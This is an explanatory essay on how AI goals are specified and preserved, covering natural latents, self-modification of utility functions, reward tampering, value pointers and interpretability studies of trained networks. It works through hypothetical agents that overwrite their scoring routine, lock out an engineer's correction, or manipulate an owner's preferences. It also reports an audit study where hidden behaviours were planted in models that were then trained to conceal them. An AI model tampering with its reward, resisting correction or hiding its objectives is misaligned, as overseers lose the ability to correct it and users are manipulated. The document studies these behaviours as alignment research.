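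If the temperatures of the split room's two halves vary independently, the air by the window and the air by the door share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant. Each half's temperature is still a natural latent over the regions inside that half, so the guarantee lets both temperatures carry over into other models. But neither theorem determines whether U should score the average of the two temperatures or score each one separately and average the results, because that choice is not about latent variables.

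### Doubts about natural latents

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about the observations, but in an ontological crisis the old and new models often disagree about them. De Blanc's agent thought it could walk from one end of the corridor to the other in three moves, then found that it needed four. Its goal still carried over to the new model, which suggests that exact agreement isn't always necessary, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

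Small differences between agents' predictions can matter a great deal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the researchers behind natural latents, raises this problem for agents whose predictions are only approximately the same. Suppose two computer disks each hold a billion random bits. Alice thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that one disk is a copy of the other, while Bob thinks the chance is one in a million. Their predictions are almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.00002 bits in either direction.

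For Alice, the disks share only 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 0.001 bits on average, so a constant is very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, they share 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 bits on average, which a constant doesn't account for. His natural latent is "the copied contents, or blank if neither disk is a copy", and nobody can work that out from Alice's constant.

One reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. The doubt seems reasonable for the disks, where the whole problem comes from an event that both agents consider extremely unlikely. Another reader wasn't sure that natural latents should be robust to small updates at all. Still, a designer who wants a guarantee can't assume that the disagreements will be harmless, especially if the machine will search for unusual situations with high scores.

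Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can compute from either observation with the same result every time. If every combination of observations has a nonzero chance of occurring, an exact natural latent exists only in the trivial case where the observations are independent. Anything measured with a noisy sensor therefore requires the approximate version. Some things that people value also leave too few traces to qualify. For example, if somebody etches a name on a plaque and launches it out of the solar system, the person named may care very much that the name is there, but no second observation on Earth will show whether it is.

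Other variables qualify as natural latents but interest no one. One critic argued that the world contains an enormous number of natural latents at every scale, including one for each obscure species of microbe, and that the theory doesn't pick out the few that matter. The main reply was that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. This helps explain why people and machines might both have a concept of temperature. It helps less with a goal about one particular room, which is a very small part of the world.

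Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that different learners converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be hard if they had to consider every possible meaning. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on this research, describes how Wentworth and Lorell study ordinary physical systems to check how well their mathematics applies.

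For the heating controller, a designer could replace "the temperature of the room" with "the temperature that can be worked out from any large region of air in this room, away from the sensor". This rules out the lamp and the candle, and it should still work when the description changes from degrees to molecules. In the split room, different regions give different temperatures, so the phrase refers to nothing, and the designer also has to say what the controller should do in that case.

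## How should an agent refer to its own utility function?

A controller that can write to its own memory can raise its score without a lamp by changing the routine that computes the score. On a cold evening, it could replace this routine with one that returns 127, the highest number its eight-bit format can hold, for every temperature. It could then idle, leaving the room at 17°C.

| Plan | Room | Score from the present routine | Score from the routine stored afterwards |
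|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 21°C | −1 | −1 |
| Idle | 17°C | −3 | −3 |
| Overwrite the routine and idle | 17°C | −3 | 127 |

A designer could have given the controller either of these instructions:

- Maximise −|x − 20|, where x is the temperature of the room.
- Maximise whatever the routine at memory address 400 returns.

Following the formula −|x − 20| and following the routine at address 400 sound alike because the routine computes that formula. But a controller that follows the formula scores the plan to overwrite the routine at −3, so it heats the room instead. A controller that follows the address scores the same plan at 127, so it overwrites the routine. In earlier winters, when neither controller had access to its own memory, nobody could have told them apart.

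### Rigid reference

Saul Kripke's distinction between names and descriptions fits this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, he called an expression rigid if it picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never picks out anything else. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as seen in the evening, is rigid. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" also picks out Venus, but it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus.

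Each of the controller's plans leads to a possible future, and what an expression refers to may depend on the future. The formula −|x − 20| refers to the same function in all of them. "The function at address 400" refers to −|x − 20| if the controller heats or idles, and to the constant function 127 if it overwrites the routine.

"Phosphorus" is an old name for Venus when seen in the morning. If both names are rigid and Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus in every possible world where Venus exists. Kripke warned that this deduction is fallacious for expressions that aren't rigid. A designer who reasons "the function at address 400 is −|x − 20|, so I can write either" makes this mistake, since the two are the same function today but not in every future the controller can bring about.

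An address can still be useful. Kripke also distinguished between using a description to *fix* what a word refers to and using it as a synonym. *Naming and Non-necessity* (Salmon, 2020) discusses Kripke's example of the metre, where the description "the length of stick S" fixes the reference of "metre". If somebody had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre, because a metre would still have been the same length.

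Programmers can use an address in two ways. One planner applies the routine currently stored at address 400 to the temperature it predicts for each plan, so a plan that overwrites the routine scores −3. Another planner predicts what the routine at address 400 *will return* after each plan, so the same plan scores 127. Both programs contain the same address, and an engineer who skimmed the code could easily miss the difference.

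An agent with full access to its own code would still need a standard for comparing scores from different utility functions before it could adopt the function with the highest scores. A 127 from one function and a −1 from another are on different scales, just as U and 2U + 100 are. If the agent's standard is the size of the number, it was already following the address.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

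So far the controller has planned for only one evening, which leaves out the later effects of overwriting the routine. If it overwrites the routine and then *heats*, the present function scores this plan at −1, the same as heating alone. But the overwritten routine scores every plan at 127, so the next day the controller has no reason to heat.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses choices of this kind. In its model, the agent's action at each step t has two parts, something it does in the world and the utility function uₜ₊₁ it will have at the next step. Each utility function scores histories of actions and observations from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later scores less weight.

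They define three ways to value an action a after a history h, where h′ is the history one step later and E is the expected value:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ × V(h′; π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ × Vₜ(h′; π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ × Vₜ(h′; πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of everything after h′. It depends on the policy choosing the later actions, which is either the agent's present policy π or the policy πₜ₊₁ that it will have after the change. The subscript in Vₜ means that the present function uₜ scores all the later steps too. A hedonistic agent instead scores each step with whatever function it has by then.

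We can compare them over two evenings, using the controller's own scores without discounting. The controller heats tonight in both plans. We assume that a controller with the constant function idles tomorrow, because all its plans get the same score.

| Agent | Keep the routine | Overwrite the routine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | −1 − 1 = −2 | 127 + 127 = 254 | Overwrites |
| Ignorant | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Either |
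| Realistic | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can't do better than adopting a utility function that scores everything 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, whatever it does in the world. In their example, a chess program exploits a bug in its text interface by submitting a command that sets its utility function to 1 instead of submitting a move. After that, it may care only about staying switched on, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether it is switched off.

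The ignorant agent uses the right function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. It therefore sees no difference between keeping the routine and overwriting it, and might do either. Everitt and colleagues expect this from designs that treat the agent as separate from its environment. Such an agent could damage itself by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

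### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The proof for the realistic agent shows that an agent that starts out choosing optimally according to its first utility function, u₁, will only hand over to successors that also choose optimally according to u₁.

Suppose that at some step the agent considers a successor that would choose badly, as judged by u₁, after some observation e′. Keeping its original policy instead would do at least as well after every other observation and strictly better after e′. In the model, the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the bad successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an agent that picks the best option won't choose it. Any successor it does choose will pick the best action by u₁ at the next step, including the best choice of its own successor, and the same argument applies to every later step.

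The controller could still replace its routine with a faster one, or replace U with 2U + 100, because the new version would make the same choices. Adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function would also block these harmless changes, and the theorem shows that the penalty is unnecessary. However, the theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might behave terribly in a situation that its predecessor's choices have ruled out.

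Hibbard proved an earlier result for an agent that rewrites itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this rule would stop even an ignorant agent from rewriting itself, because the rule breaks every tie in favour of no change. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It rests on the same argument that the critic made in the dispute about hardware faults.

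### What the proof takes for granted

The realistic agent has to predict correctly how its successor will behave. Suppose somebody offers the controller a faster scoring routine that, because of a bug, returns 127 for everything. If the controller wrongly predicts that it will still heat tomorrow, it values the new routine at −2, the same as the old one, and may install it. A realistic agent that is mistaken about itself can therefore make the same error as an ignorant one. In the model, the agent already knows what each rewrite will do, and Everitt and colleagues say future work should have the agent learn this instead.

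The proof also holds only if the world doesn't react to which function the agent has stored. For example, a gas supplier might cut off any house whose controller has a target above 19°C. If the controller keeps its target of 20°C, the room will fall to 12°C, which scores −8 on its present function, −|x − 20|. If it rewrites its target to 19°C, the room will stay at 19°C, which scores −1 on the same function. The controller should therefore rewrite its target because it judges the future by its present function. Rigid reference fixes which function the controller uses to compare futures, but doesn't guarantee that the controller will keep that function.

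The theorem also requires the agent to start with the best possible policy, which real programs can only approximate. It assumes that only the agent changes the function, so it doesn't cover changes made by an engineer. And it doesn't rule out an agent leaving the function unchanged but feeding it false observations, as the controller did with the lamp.

### The button and the box

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar distinction for agents that learn from rewards. In their example, AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. An agent that maximises the reward signal could try to work out what the programmers like, but it would get even more reward by taking control of the button, a strategy researchers call wireheading.

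The programmers could build the button into the agent, as a box that calculates what reward people would want to give. The box could also penalise attempts to modify it. But an agent that maximises the box's future output would still gain from getting past these defences, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. Demski and Garrabrant's solution is for the agent to use the current version of the box to score the predicted outcome of every plan, including plans to hack the box. The current box gives those plans low scores, so the agent has no reason to carry them out.

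Demski and Garrabrant borrow Dewey's term "observation-utility maximizer" for agents that work this way. Fitting that label isn't enough to keep an agent from seizing its reward button, because an agent that maximises its reward signal also has a utility function over histories, which adds up the rewards in each one. That function gives a very high score to a history in which the agent seizes the button and presses it all day. To avoid this, the agent has to use its present function, and that function has to score something other than the signal.

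### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its rewards. They distinguish between the intended reward function, which fits the task, and the implemented one, which is a program on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. They draw a diagram of what causes what, and look for a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the implemented function, to a reward. If there is no such chain, the agent can't gain by changing the function. (If there is one, the agent might gain, but the diagram alone can't show that it will.)

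The main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The agent can flip either number by stepping on its tile. At the start, the numbers are wrongly set to reward rocks, but if the agent passes the user, the user corrects them to reward diamonds and penalise rocks.

An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. It maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the grid at time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that instead score the whole future with their current reward function, maximising Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the time of the decision.

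That leaves open what the agent should assume about its own later choices, since it may have a different function by then. For example, it could push rocks into the goal area for an hour and then, after a correction, push them all out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the agent, which differ in the same way as the realistic and ignorant agents in the 2016 paper.

| Agent | Treatment of the reward function | Collects |
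|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward signal | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for its own later changes | Avoids the user and both tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if it will never change | Leaves both tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

These results again assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate, which would break this assumption.

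The stored function can also stay the same while the meaning of its input changes. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box makes rewards depend on the agent's model of the world, and Everitt and colleagues note that an update may change how that model encodes its beliefs. If an update makes the controller's model store temperatures in Fahrenheit, a room at 20°C is stored as 68, and −|x − 20| gives it −48 instead of 0. The function is now highest for a room at 20°F, or about −7°C. A controller that foresees this has a reason to block the update, or to convert its function to the new units as part of it.

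### When the preserved function is wrong

The agent that collects rocks behaves exactly as the theorem about realistic agents implies. It protects its utility function from corruption, and it would have treated a change to the correct function as corruption.

Suppose an installer types 10 instead of 20, so the controller maximises −|x − 10|. It idles tonight, which gives 17°C and a score of −7. An engineer will fix the mistake tomorrow unless the controller locks its settings. If the engineer fixes it, the controller will heat to 21°C tomorrow, which scores −11 on its present function, for a total of −18. If it locks its settings and idles again, the total is −14, so it locks them. On the function the installer meant to type, tomorrow's score would be −1 with the correction and −3 with the lock.

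Everitt and colleagues list two related problems in the 2016 paper. If designers want an agent to learn its values by gradually changing its utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also switch off experiments that would correct its beliefs about the world if they lower its expected score.

A controller that plans as if its utility function will never change expects to idle tomorrow whether or not it locks its settings. Both options score −14, so it has no reason to keep the engineer out. The controller is correctable because it doesn't account for future changes to its function, which looked like a defect earlier. But it also has no reason to let the engineer in or to protect its function from accidents. In the grid, the agent gets corrected because the user stands on its way to the goal area, and it has no reason to walk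 around them.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Some standard learning methods may already favor one of the designs. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so it may naturally ignore later changes to the agent's utility function. SARSA uses the choices the agent actually goes on to make, so some versions may take those changes into account.

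### Pointing at what people value

A designer who can't write down the right function might tell the machine to maximise "what these people value". This expression isn't rigid, because people's values can change, and the machine may be able to change them.

Suppose the owner likes a room at 20°C, and the controller can play recordings about the benefits of the cold until the owner prefers 17°C. If the controller does this and idles, the room scores 0 on the owner's new preferences, whereas heating to 21°C scores −1 on the old ones. This is like the plan to overwrite the scoring routine, except that the controller changes the owner instead of the memory cell. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug, which would be easy to satisfy.

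They propose looking for *stable pointers to value*. A stable pointer refers indirectly to values that the machine can't access directly, without encouraging the machine to tamper with where those values are stored. Even identifying the people whose values these are can go wrong, because a machine that recognises humans only by their typical appearance might accept something that only looks human.

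Learning can create the same incentive. Dewey proposed an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates as it gains experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, this agent weighs each possible future by the distribution it would have in that future:

value of an action = Σ P(history | action) × Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

The outer sum covers possible histories, and the inner one covers utility functions. An agent's actions affect its history, so they may also affect which function it ends up with.

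Suppose the controller assigns equal probability to the owner wanting 20°C and wanting 17°C. If it asks an open question, it gets a true answer and then either heats (−1) or idles (0), for an average score of −0.5. It could instead ask, "You'd rather save money and have it at 17°C, wouldn't you?", to which this owner always says yes. If the designer's rule treats every yes as true, the controller will ask this leading question, because the answer will make it certain that the owner wants 17°C, and it can then score 0 by idling.

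Under a better rule, the agent would treat the answer as no evidence, because the owner says yes in either case. Idling then scores 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 0 = −1.5, and heating scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.5. Both are worse than the −0.5 from asking an open question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, established conditions under which some agents have a motive to choose their own values, and constructed an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

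Everitt and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. In one such design, the agent treats the intended function as a fixed but unknown fact and everything people tell it as evidence about that function. In the grid example, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the designer has to specify how people's words and actions relate to what they want, and the agent can't check this against the data, because it never observes the intended function. If this specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value information so highly that it interrogates the user by force.

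### Learning from labelled examples

Another approach is to show the machine examples of what people want, much as people introduce some words by pointing at a sample and saying that the word refers to whatever the sample is made of. Demski's follow-up note, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers a machine that learns to build bridges. It first learns a physical model of the world, and then learns from labelled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. This deals with several earlier problems. Playing a film of a bridge in front of the camera doesn't count, because the physical model contains no bridge. If the model changes, the machine can relearn the concept from the same examples.

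However, the samples fit more than one concept. "The situations that people labelled as building a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the concept of building a bridge does. If the labellers made mistakes on 10 examples out of 1,000, the intended concept fits 990 of the labels and the other fits all 1,000. Extra negative examples don't help, because people have to label those too. A machine that learned the second concept would try to affect the labels.

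Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds, including ones in which a bridge is built but nobody is there to label it. In those cases, the two concepts lead to different answers. This requires the machine to explain the situations in its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

### Who gives the feedback, and when

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the source of the feedback matters. In standard reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from within that situation, so people who have taken the drug judge whether taking it was good. In a *decoupled* arrangement, the feedback comes from somewhere else, such as people who haven't taken it. The machine can then learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt. But people outside a situation may not know enough to judge it. One proposal is to simulate a person many times and split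 hard questions among the copies.

The machine could also choose each action by how much people would approve of it, without planning to raise their approval later. It would then have no long-term plan to change anybody's preferences. But it would depend on a learned model of people's judgment, and might lose out to machines that plan ahead.

A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad pointer by optimising less. It takes a range of plans that people trust on average and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f. If the scores in this range are too high by c on average, the chosen plan's expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.02°C and the top 1% of plans, the bound is 2°C. But nothing in particular keeps the system a quantilizer when it rewrites itself. *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes applying the method to question-answering systems that themselves estimate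 which range is safe and what is valuable.

A designer could also make the pointer rigid by including a date, as in "what the owner wanted on the day of installation". The agent would then gain nothing from the recordings about the cold, but it would also ignore any change of mind. An owner who later had a baby and wanted 22°C would still get 20°C.

Everitt and colleagues describe a design that handles the case of the baby better. The agent uses the reward function that people *would* have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. For the controller, this policy might be to hold 20°C and never play recordings. The owner would still have had the baby and asked for 22°C, so the target is 22°C. Heating to 21°C scores −1, and talking the owner into 17°C scores −5. The target depends on events that the controller can predict but not influence, so it is the same whichever plan the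 controller picks.

The weakness of this design is that the controller may ignore a request that nobody would have made under the harmless policy. For example, if the controller overheats the room one night and damages the owner's piano, the owner may ask for 18°C from then on. Under the harmless policy, the piano would be fine and the owner would still want 22°C, so the controller keeps heating to 22°C. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent plan as if its *learning process* will never change, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process. The owner could then switch the controller to a process that uses the current setting on the dial.

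## What have experiments found when they look for the goals of trained systems?

When an engineer trains a neural network to run the heating, with U as the score, she installs the network without the score. The installed network consists of millions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns sensor readings into a command for the valve. The training program adjusted these numbers in small steps that raised U, but the installed file doesn't label any of them as a target, a score or a penalty.

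### The objective nobody wrote

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish two possible meanings of "the network's objective". The training objective, which they call the base objective, is written by programmers, and the learning procedure uses it to select among possible systems. The learned goal, which they call the mesa-objective, is the criterion the trained system uses to select among its own possible outputs. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training.

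A trained system may have no learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer searched for a good shape, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The trained heating network might likewise apply a set of thresholds without searching. We could still ascribe to it a "behavioural objective", the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. But a brick has a behavioural objective too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone wouldn't single out one objective.

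If there is a learned goal, it can differ from the training objective without lowering the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. In the simulated winters, the sensor presumably always matched the room, so a network that pursues −|sensor reading − 20| would score as well as one that pursues U. The engineer would find out which goal the network has when something, such as a lamp beside the sensor, makes the reading differ from the room's temperature.

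On this definition, whether a system has a learned goal depends on its internal structure, so experimenters have to look inside. (Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent goal. They think this is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.)

### A chip that engineers already understood

Looking inside a system is useful only if the methods work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's early games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against the right answer. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running the first ten seconds of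 Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

In one experiment they broke the transistors one at a time. They forced a transistor's input on, started a game, and counted a failure if the chip never drew the first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

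Jonas and Kording consider it badly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do, because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a fourth game might well depend on a different set. The chip plays Donkey Kong because of the program it reads from memory, so a search of the silicon would not find the game.

The other methods also produced suggestive patterns. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, though the five that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting that brightness. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together detected the chip's clock and the signal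 for reading and writing memory. None of these methods recovered the organisation that engineering students learn, in which one part fetches an instruction, another decodes it, and an arithmetic unit carries it out on numbers held in registers.

Jonas and Kording attribute much of the failure to the games, which use many operations at once. A program that repeated a single sum would have made the breakages easier to interpret. Starting from a theory would also have helped, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them. They recommend that scientists test their methods on systems they already understand before trusting those methods on brains. The later experiments on neural networks had some of these advantages, since the tasks were narrow and the experimenters had a definite idea of what to look for.

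### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

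Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the three, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped to predict the choice even for a given number of steps. A system that chose by how far it had to walk would not use this distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that nearby cheese triggers one of them.

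They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations, the numbers it computes as the network runs, form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They picked out by eye eleven channels whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. To check this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. In the control, where the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

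Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. This change didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other circuits for finding cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but they could equally represent a belief about where the cheese is. The heating controller shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose it predicts 21°C for heating and 17°C for idling. If an engineer lowers the target from 20 to 18, the scores become −3 and −1, and the controller idles. If she instead leaves the target at 20 and adds 2 to both predictions, they become 23°C and 19°C, and the scores are again −3 and −1. Both edits have the same effect on the valve, but only the first changes the utility function.

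Another of their experiments suggests that the maze edits are closer to the second kind. They recorded how the network's activations in a maze differ with and without cheese, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if it hadn't detected any. *Adding* the difference didn't change how often the network chose the cheese, though we would expect it to if the difference measured how strongly the network pursues cheese. So the study seems to have located what the network's behaviour is directed at, in a form that experimenters can change, but it didn't find anything that scores the cheese against the corner.

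### Plans in a box-pushing game

The evidence of internal search is better in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error and had no built-in planner or model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and in which direction a box would later leave it, and another predicted whether and from which direction the player would later arrive there. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the experimenters held the player still for its first five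 moves, the network kept computing and its plans became more accurate.

They also tested whether the plans affect behaviour. They made 25 levels in which the player can take a short or a long route and 25 in which a box can, then rotated and reflected these to get 200 of each kind. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route.

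| Layer | Player, probe's pattern | Player, random pattern | Box, probe's pattern | Box, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, so some of the effect must come from just disturbing the network. The probes' patterns still did much better in every layer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) argues against testing on simple hand-made levels, since most of those levels don't require long-term plans, and uses levels that a greedy player can't solve.

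Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store paths. A high value on a square of a "right" channel, for example, means that a box or the player will move right from there. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets, and its parameters extend them one square at a time from both ends. Walls and other obstacles put negative values on a path, and these spread back along it and erase it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

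When the experimenters erased the long-term memory of all 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To test whether the number of channels explained the difference, they also erased 37 path channels at random, and the share fell by 41.3%. This experiment is more informative than breaking transistors one by one, because the experimenters had predicted which parts would matter and for what. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

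Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this settles whether a trained agent can have a learned goal in Hubinger's sense. They also compare that goal with the training objective, which deducted 0.1 per step. If one route to a target takes 6 steps and another takes 10, the shorter one scores 0.4 higher under the training objective, but the values in the path channels don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path is the first to join a box to a target, and the experimenters used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

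This is the most convincing case so far, though it only partly fits the definition. The network does search, and its channels give positive values to moves that lead to a target and negative values to moves that are blocked. But its preference for short routes comes from how the search operates and isn't part of any score, so an engineer who wanted to raise the penalty for each step would find no number to edit. The study also explains only what the network does on a Sokoban board, because the network's channels have no variables for anything outside the board.

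### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a comparable account of how one chooses what to write. Researchers have instead planted a behaviour in a model and tested whether an investigator can find it, which is close to what Jonas and Kording advised. Marks and colleagues published an audit for hidden objectives in 2025, but such work had produced only a handful of models to practise on before *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided 56.

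The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of good evasions, and the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method.

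The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each of the 56 in 16 separate attempts. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions wouldn't know which to act on.

| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary conversation) | 35.5% |
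| Automated completion of raw text | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated openings that the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Reports from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the activations | 22.3% |

For the top three tools, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers together. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation.

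The averages combine very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. By having the model complete raw text, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder method of hiding the behaviour, and in 82.6% with the stronger method. The gains were modest on models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger method. Tools that examine activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier document-trained models, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

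As of 2026, an automated investigator with good tools finds a planted behaviour a little over half the time, and the hardest models to audit may be the more realistic ones. Finding a behaviour also doesn't establish that the model has a goal. An investigator who correctly finds that a model flatters people hasn't shown that it searches for replies that please them. The model might flatter without any such search, just as a bottle cap holds water without searching for a way to do it. By contrast, the Sokoban studies describe a mechanism in detail, but in a system that nobody had trained to hide anything.

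### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of language models directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

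They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and chose these numbers to fit the answers as closely as possible with this formula:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the two averages are equal. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

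Dewey's construction gives every agent a utility function, so finding one that fits would mean nothing. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back. By default, they sample about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. For GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices on the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more predictable, and the largest had cyclic preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in under 1% of cases.

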